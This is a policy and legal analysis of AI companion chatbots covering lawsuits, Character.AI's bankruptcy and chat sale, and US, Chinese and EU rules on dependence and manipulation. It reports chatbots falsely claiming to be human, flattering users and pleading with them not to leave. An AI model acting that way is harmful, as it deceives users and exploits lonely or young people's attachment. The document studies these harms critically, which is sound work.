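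OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Raine broke ChatGPT's terms of use and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages could help OpenAI show that it tried to protect him, but they could also help his parents, because OpenAI will have to explain why it let the conversations continue when its software detected the danger so often.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, most of them involving adults. Four concerned suicides, and in the other three, surviving users blamed ChatGPT for delusions and mental breakdowns. Those three come closest to testing whether a company is liable for a chatbot's psychological effects on adults, but even they allege much more serious harm than being unable to stop using it.

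MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by June 2026. Because Character.AI has settled many of its cases, the suits against OpenAI are the most likely to produce the first verdict, though OpenAI can also afford to settle.

OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raine suit. Parents can set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, turn off its memory and get an alert if it detects signs of acute distress. Turning off memory could weaken attachment to the chatbot, but only for teenagers whose parents link their accounts and know to do it.

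### What the states have alleged

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that the design of the characters "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", which is close to the argument that revenue rewards dependence. It mentions characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. It also accuses the company of running an "uncontrolled experiment" on the state's children and residents (quoted in Phillips, *The Ticker Tape*).

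Kentucky's suit could test whether putting engagement first is unlawful, because a state doesn't have to link a particular design to a particular death. But the complaint, like most of the states' social media cases, is about children, and it also covers self-harm and privacy, so the state could win without any ruling on engagement.

Other states have applied pressure without going to court. A month before Kentucky sued, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, urging stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers. Their letter covered general assistants, and they treated flattery itself as a danger. The letter could not compel the companies to make changes.

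Florida brought a wide-ranging civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, which Ferguson praised while explaining why the FTC would wait. California's suit against OpenAI, announced in November, concerns cybersecurity incidents rather than user dependence. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

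After these actions, companies mostly changed who may use their chatbots, and did much less to change how the chatbots treat the remaining users. Luka added age checks, Character.AI stopped open-ended chats with minors, and OpenAI gave parents controls. Companies had good reason to start with minors, because the lawsuits that threatened them most were about children. The changes do little for adults who talk to companion chatbots late into the night.

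Characters in Character.AI's adult product were also still claiming to be human more than two years after Sewell Setzer's death, a fault that ordinary consumer law could address. In November 2026, Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. One Character.AI character answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, said it was "quite human". Most users would take the Wilde character's answer as part of the act, but a confused or isolated person might not.

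### Character.AI without teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. It also introduced a system for estimating users' ages and promised teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company gave questions from regulators as one of its reasons for the changes.

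Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation no other company had taken responsibility in this way. According to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Character.AI called the steps more conservative than its peers'. Giving up a feature central to its business went much further than the limits on minors that courts and states later obtained from Meta. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway let the case continue, so the threat of liability very probably contributed.

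Character.AI also sought more revenue from its remaining users. It started showing advertisements in mid-2025 and selling in-app purchases in early 2026. The company was under legal pressure to move away from children, but its need for money gave it new reasons to keep adults talking.

### Why the company failed

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and cites high development costs.

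The court filings give an unusually detailed account of an AI companion's finances. Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). In August 2026 the app took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, its highest monthly total, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month.

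Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff from January to August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the figures from the news site 404 Media. Those two costs alone averaged about $9.5 million a month, about $4 million more than the company's revenue in its best month.

Lawsuits therefore cannot explain most of the loss. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the filings, in which the company says that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

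Legal trouble may still explain why Character.AI ran out of money when it did. Other AI companies have covered high costs by repeatedly raising money from investors. Character.AI could not, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. Losing teenage users may also have hurt the company. It reported over 20 million monthly users in 2025 and 12 million in the declaration, without stating whether the second figure dates from after the ban. Only about a tenth of its US accounts belonged to people registered as minors, but some children will have given a false age.

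The company's business left it needing new money, which liability made harder to find. If investors had been willing to keep funding it, the company might have survived its lawsuits, as larger companies have.

Character.AI's revenue in August was about 44 cents per monthly user, while computing cost an average of about 58 cents per user. People spent two hours a day on the service, and the company lost money on them even before paying its staff. This is the best evidence so far that the cost of serving users can make heavy use unprofitable.

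However, the company responded to those costs by moving to cheaper chips, adapting freely available models instead of building its own, and selling more advertising, rather than by shortening its conversations. Monthly computing spending fell from $13.8 million in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026, and advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. If both trends had continued for another year, revenue would probably have covered computing costs. The company's failure shows that two hours of a user's attention a day brought in less money than it cost to serve in 2026, but this may not be true for the next owner.

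### The sale of the app and its chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy made users' conversations an asset the company could sell. Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the states then set nine conditions and that the company's draft sale contract included none of them.

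Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first offer for the app, $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose its bid to open the auction. Character.AI tried to keep the company's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

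On 23 November, 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the planned auction of Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). People had told characters posing as therapists about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The files linked each chat to a profile and, for some users, to a risk score that Character.AI had assigned. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when a user asked.

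The objection is based on privacy, like Italy's case against Replika, but the danger is closely related to dependence. A company could use a record of what a lonely person has confided over two years to work out what would keep that person talking or buying. Deleting the record would protect users, but it would also take away the companions that some of them are attached to.

Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million. Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Character.AI says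 that the buyer will keep the app running, that adults will keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or their data will transfer. Excluding under-18 accounts addresses one of the states' main concerns, but it can't protect a child whom the company has mistaken for an adult.

Buyers in bankruptcy sales can usually take a business without its old debts. Families or states that later win money from Character.AI may therefore have to claim it from what is left of the old company, while the new owner keeps running the app. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the judge could still make approval conditional on the privacy terms the states want.

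## Laws written for companion chatbots in US states and China

Under general consumer law, a regulator has to argue case by case that a companion chatbot's pleas misled or hurt someone. A law written for chatbots can make much of that argument unnecessary. If it forbids a companion chatbot from telling children it feels lonely, the regulator only has to prove that the chatbot said this to a child.

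Supporters also think ordinary consumer law makes the wrong assumption about users. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that internet rules are written for a rational person who can read a notice and decide for themselves. They say a companion can wear down that ability over months, so they want protections that continue throughout the relationship. JCOTS points to social media, where voluntary commitments mostly failed while governments waited for better evidence. It recommends aiming laws at design features rather than content, and reviewing them once they have been in force for a while.

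Opponents reply that states already have the powers they need. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

### Five laws compared

These laws mainly require companies to tell users repeatedly that the chatbot is not human, have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, treat children differently from adults, and prevent particular chatbot behaviour, such as flattery. Only the last requirement directly addresses chatbots that plead with users to stay.

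New York and California each passed a first law in 2025 and a second in 2026. China's national rules came in between.

| Law | In force from | Reminders | Limits on relational behaviour | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | All users, every three hours | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors, every three hours | None beyond sexual content for minors | Injured users; at least $1,000 per violation |
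| China | 15 July 2026 | All users, every two hours | No inducing dependence or obstructing exit; no virtual partners for minors | Regulators; suspension, fines up to about $30,000 |
| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | None added | Twelve restricted features for minors | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors, periodically | Fourteen behaviours to prevent with minors | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for each violation; injured children |

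### The first two state laws

New York's 2025 law covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and then at least every three hours. It must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, according to ETO AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

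California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. A general assistant could meet this definition even if its maker did not intend it as a companion. While the bill was pending, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could cover business chatbots with an incidental social use.

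SB 243 requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Operators must also have a suicide protocol that covers users of any age. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

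A company could obey both laws and still sell a companion chatbot that sends messages begging users not to leave. The three-hour reminders also come too late for the average Character.AI user, who spent about two hours a day on the service and would not see one even if all that time were in one sitting.

### New York's twelve restricted features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), companies may not offer people under 18 a chatbot that does any of the following:

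1. suggests that it is human, alive or feels human emotions
2. implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. gives personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
4. flatters the user
5. brings up the user's emotions unprompted
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
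8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation
9. promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
11. optimises engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

The first eight cover most of the relational designs that worry researchers. The eleventh is weaker than it looks because companies write their own guardrails, so a company with no guardrail against long sessions could keep optimising for them.

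New York's law covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally, as well as customer service, research and technical tools that can't respond on other topics. New York has therefore largely dropped the distinction between companions and assistants.

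The restrictions also apply to adults until a company has checked their age. Before offering these features, it must use an approved or reasonable method to determine that the user is not a minor, and the user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. From New Year's Day, a 45-year-old ChatGPT user in Albany whose age OpenAI has not checked should get the version for minors.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told ABC News that several categories leave it unclear where normal conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports two of the forum's examples. "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the memory rule may stop the chatbot from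 using the earlier message to warn them.

The rule's second example is a serious flaw. Memory can strengthen a user's attachment, but it also lets a chatbot give safer advice, and the rule makes no exception for safety.

The law applies if a chatbot shows a restricted feature "at any point", so a single bad reply might count as a violation. If a court counted each flattering message as a separate violation, 1,000 of them could cost a company $25 million.

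### California's second law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, praising a child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. A companion also must not present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. If the user were a child, this would cover the kind of quarrel on BIMOBIMO that used up a woman's free messages.

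New York restricts some chatbot outputs, while California considers the company's efforts to prevent them. A company that tests its chatbot carefully but misses one flattering reply would face less legal risk in California. However, California families can sue over serious emotional distress, while only the attorney general can enforce New York's new law.

California also sets limits that apply regardless of what a conversation contains. By default, a child can chat for one hour per session and two hours a day, and notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off, with some exceptions for memory from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertisements, but they can show advertisements related to products the child mentions in the current session. This makes what a child confides less commercially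 valuable, but companies can still earn revenue from additional messages.

Companies must also pay for an independent safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue in August 2026 was running at about $64 million a year. Until then, the audits will therefore cover OpenAI and Google but few, if any, specialist companion apps. The evidence that chatbots manipulate users who say goodbye is strongest for those apps.

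SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in which neither it nor SB 243 requires break reminders for children. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027.

### The other states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027.

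All twelve states required disclosure and a suicide protocol. Ten of them, all but New York and Rhode Island, also imposed extra duties towards minors. These duties generally included reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against techniques that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards. California's SB 243 has no rule on engagement, however, so at most nine of the ten addressed it. New laws in California and New York raise that maximum to eleven, which is every state except Rhode Island.

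The count of states with companion laws remains at least twelve because California and New York were already included. JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation in 2026 by the end of July, but it included a wider range of chatbot laws.

Most of the state laws apply the extra duties when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia require some companies to estimate ages. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, which is stricter than requiring a company to try to prevent them. Washington's disclosure rules protect adults the most, because companies there must stop chatbots from expressly telling anyone that they are human.

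### China's rules

In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over a fifth said they wanted to chat only with AI and not real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that much would depend on whether the draft the government released in December 2025 covered only companions or almost every chatbot. The final text excludes tools for customer service, factual questions, work, education and research, unless they also involve continuing emotional interaction.

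A full translation by a Japanese law firm, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows four sets of duties that bear on dependence:

- **Dependence.** Article 8 forbids companies to cater excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 says that companies may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
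- **Reminders.** A company must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If it detects signs of excessive dependence, it must also show a prominent notice that the content comes from AI.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to exit, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must promptly stop the service. Article 19 forbids it to obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.
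- **Minors.** Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companions, and all minors get a special mode with options such as time limits and controls for parents.

The ban on inducing dependence may be hard to enforce. Read literally, Article 8 would require a regulator to prove excessive catering, dependence and damage to real relationships, which raises the same problems of proof as a consumer case. Article 10 would require evidence of the company's aims. Article 19 is much easier to apply because it concerns a single observable act, and it protects adults as well as children.

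China's fines are small, with a maximum of about $30,000 for violations that harm someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The greater threat to a company is that regulators can order it to stop providing the service. Chinese regulators also receive information that American regulators largely lack. A company must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion and again when the companion reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and the assessment must cover how long people use the service.

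No fine under the rules is publicly known, but companies changed their products before the rules took effect. ByteDance announced that Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, would close its feature for creating custom characters on 15 July. Its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao announced similar closures. ByteDance separated companions from its assistant but still offers them, and users who moved to the companion app may be no less dependent.

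### What a companion may say to a 16-year-old and a 30-year-old

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a 16-year-old girl, "I'll be sad if you leave," just after she asks to log off, and later says the same to a 30-year-old man. Neither user thinks the chatbot is human, and the company has sent all the notices the law requires.

| Place and date | To the 16-year-old | To the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
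| New York and California, today | Lawful under the companion laws | Lawful under the companion laws |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Unlawful | Lawful only after an age check |
| California, from 1 July 2027 | Unlawful if the company took no reasonable measures to prevent it | Lawful if the company has established his age |
| Rhode Island, from 2027 | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| China, today | Unlawful if it delays her exit, or if the companion is a virtual partner or relative | Unlawful if it delays his exit |

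In New York, the sentence falls under two of the twelve features because it suggests that the chatbot feels human emotions and it is an emotional appeal. But if a proper age check mistakenly identifies the girl as an adult and the company doesn't know she is a minor, the company has probably not broken the law. In California, the company would have to show what it had done to prevent such claims of emotion. In the other states with duties towards minors, the answer depends on how each law describes emotional manipulation, but the 30-year-old will rarely be protected.

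In China, a company breaks Article 19 if its companion chatbot keeps talking after a user presses the exit button. If the user only types "I should get some sleep", a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as an exit request.

### How bargaining changed the bills

The first versions of SB 243 addressed dependence much more directly. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes a duty to prevent companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the product more. The bill also required reminders for all users. Both provisions were still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered it in July 2025, but neither is in the law that Newsom signed.

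Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against this and other measures in the first six months of the session, according to an advocacy group's estimate in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said industry pressure had "heavily watered down" the law, and called it "basically a Nothing Burger". The timing supports his claim, though legislators may also have feared that courts would reject the rules. A year later, SB 1119 brought back several limits on engagement, but only for children and without the explicit ban on unpredictable rewards. An earlier version also required annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

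In New York, bargaining over S9051 mostly weakened its enforcement. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. The first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to harm themselves and the user did so, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed, unless the company proved otherwise. This would have made it easier for families to establish causation, which is a problem for them in product liability suits. The first version also barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" when talking to minors.

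The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that private suits would create "unquantifiable litigation risk" and asked legislators to give the 2025 law time to work. The next version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-A* (2026), dropped the private suits, the presumption and the ban on pronouns. But it extended the flattery rule to all flattery, not just flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety.

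New York's rules on chatbot flattery are stricter than the sponsors first proposed, but only the attorney general can sue companies that break them. The rules' effect will depend largely on how many cases the attorney general has the staff and the will to bring.

### Whether reminders help

The users who protested over GPT-4o were attached to it even though they knew it was software, so reminding them of that every three hours would have told them nothing new. The closest evidence also suggests that reminders have little effect, since TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use.

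Reminders could also do harm. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that telling isolated people that their confidant isn't human may deepen their distress, and that some people confide in chatbots precisely because chatbots aren't human. Their warning is plausible but doesn't come from an experiment, and there is no known randomised trial of the reminders that these state laws require.

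The better argument for reminders is that they prevent deception. The 76-year-old man who set out to meet a chatbot believed it was a real person, and a clear notice might have saved him. A notice shown when the chatbot claims to be human would prevent deception better than one shown at fixed intervals. Time limits like California's go further than reminders, although similar limits on video games had little success.

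### Age checks and privacy

A law that treats children differently requires companies to find out which users are children. Adults may then have to show identification or scan their faces before discussing something as private as a divorce with a chatbot, and a leak could connect their names to what they said. China requires companies to collect users' ages and the details of an emergency contact or guardian when users register.

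New York tries to reduce the privacy risk of age checks by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Companies must normally delete the information immediately. California relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device or app store, so a chatbot company need not examine anyone's documents. Companies there can also avoid checking ages by giving all users, including adults, the protections for children, which would protect privacy too.

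### Free speech

American courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content, unless the state can show a compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court used this test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, has raised First Amendment concerns about New York's law. The rule against personal opinions looks especially vulnerable, because it would apply even to a chatbot that told a child, as its own view, that bullying is wrong.

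States can reply that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech, a question that a federal judge left open in 2025. They can also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling helps them defend restrictions on sexual content, but it did not address non-sexual statements such as a companion's claim to feel sad.

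Rules about how the product works are probably safer in court than rules about what it says. A court could uphold California's limits on session length, memory and notifications without deciding whether a chatbot has opinions. Both states' new laws keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one provision.

In China's rules, the article that forbids companies to induce dependence also forbids "historical nihilism" and content that violates "core socialist values". The objection matters because a government that can punish companies for a chatbot's manipulative output can use the same power against political output.

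### Adults and federal law

JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, yet most state limits on behaviour protect only minors, partly because adults have a stronger claim to choose for themselves. China's rules can hurt adults who choose to use companions. One user, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). But a rule like China's against making it harder for users to leave would not take away anyone's companion.

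China's rules also leave some vulnerable adults without special protection. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the rules identify vulnerable groups too crudely and should take users' mental condition into account. That could help a depressed 35-year-old, but the company would first have to find out that he was depressed.

JCOTS reports that several American states also focused on minors because of an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025, which discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks Congress to override them with legislation. New York's 2025 law, which requires reminders for adults, is therefore more vulnerable to federal action than the state's stricter law for minors.

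Congress could override state laws for children by passing its own. As introduced in 2025, the GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions, which is stricter than New York's and California's laws. The Senate's CHAT Act would let minors use companions with a parent's consent. Congress has passed neither bill. If it passed one based on parental consent and overrode state law, a companion in New York could again tell a 16-year-old that it would be sad if she left, as long as her parents had agreed to let her use it.

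## European Union rules on manipulative and addictive design

In May 2026 the EU had no law specifically for AI companions. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, pointed to broader laws that might apply, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and data protection law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has since proposed two laws. The KIDS Act, published on 17 September, would limit how chatbots build relationships with children. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules on manipulative and addictive design for consumers of any age. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that no EU legislative text had used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions before.

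| Rule | Status | People protected | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Everyone | No manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Minors | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence; limits on memory |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | All consumers | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces |
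| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | All consumers | A way to switch off addictive features |

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans a short list of AI practices outright. Two of the bans could cover an AI companion. The first is on manipulation, and an authority would have to prove four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
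2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique, but it still has to prove distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. It can fine a large company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

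The Act does not define significant harm. In guidance first published in February 2025, the Commission advised authorities to decide case by case, considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the victims are. One of its examples of psychological harm is a companion app that imitates human speech and emotion, makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The Commission therefore thinks Article 5 can apply to companion apps. But because the example includes a risk of suicidal behaviour, the guidance leaves open whether dependence alone is significant harm.

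The guidance also defines vulnerability narrowly. It does not treat loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can be lonely. An authority acting against a company for exploiting lonely adults would therefore usually have to use the first ban. That ban does not require proof that the company meant to harm anyone, and the guidance extends it to manipulation that a model has learned in training.

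Slow attachment fits the four conditions poorly. Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year and by the end has stopped seeing his friends. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, harm can accumulate over time. But the authority would need to identify a decision that the chatbot distorted, and it may find only several hundred small decisions, such as staying another ten minutes or skipping one evening out. It would also have to show that the chatbot was likely to cause the harm. The randomised trials so far have found that warmer chatbots increase attachment, but not that they measurably damage emotional health within a month.

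In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) observes that legislators did not design the Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. Article 5 will probably be most useful after a catastrophe, when the harm is obvious and an authority can read what the chatbot said beforehand.

### What the KIDS Act would require

Under the KIDS Act, an authority would not have to prove significant harm. Article 14 would require companies whose chatbots are accessible to minors to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal is less strict than her statement. Roeingh reads Article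 14 as targeting designs that can turn companionship into dependence, while leaving companionship itself legal.

The same duties would apply to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots", so a company could not avoid them by calling its product an assistant. Companies would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards. They could not activate a chatbot automatically or display it prominently inside a social network, video platform or game, or encourage minors to use it there.

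New York's new law lists things a chatbot may not do with a child, such as claim to have human feelings, and a company can quickly test for many of them. Under the KIDS Act, companies would instead need to predict how an ongoing relationship with a chatbot would affect a child. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful in isolation, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old might also react differently. This approach fits how dependence develops better than a list of forbidden sentences does, but companies will find it harder to know in advance whether their products are legal.

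Roeingh also sees a gap in Article 14 because it does not expressly address model training, which can make a chatbot agreeable without anyone intending it. The gap may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers how the system behaves. A company whose training produced a clingy chatbot would still have to correct it.

The exemption for micro and small enterprises is a bigger weakness. They would not have to monitor their chatbots after launch, and tests before launch are most likely to miss harms such as dependence that takes months to develop. EU law generally counts a company as micro or small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The average companion app earns far less than that, so the exemption probably covers many companion app makers.

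### Parents as gatekeepers

The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from holding accounts on social media and video services that present certain risks, and would require supervised accounts at 13 and 14. Days before the proposal's publication, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported that the Commission also planned to restrict chatbots for children under 15. The published proposal does not ban chatbots for that age group, and would let children under 13 use them through parent-controlled tools.

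In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions this difference, using a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general AI chatbots at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with these tools. A control that parents have to switch on would at least reveal some of this hidden use, unless children got round it by claiming to be adults.

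The survey also gives some reason to treat companions more strictly than other chatbots. Among teenagers who used companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Galissaire warns that these answers are not evidence of addiction. They also do not show that companions cause the difference, since teenagers who find it hard to stop may be more drawn to companions.

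### The memory problem

Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. The Commission's reasons are that stored memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory also makes a chatbot seem to know the user, so a companion that asks how yesterday's argument with a friend turned out feels more like a friend than one that starts afresh each day.

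Unlike New York's law, the proposal makes an exception where using earlier information is necessary for safety. This matters if, for example, a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help with a goodbye letter to her class. Without information from Monday's conversation, the chatbot may respond as if she were changing schools.

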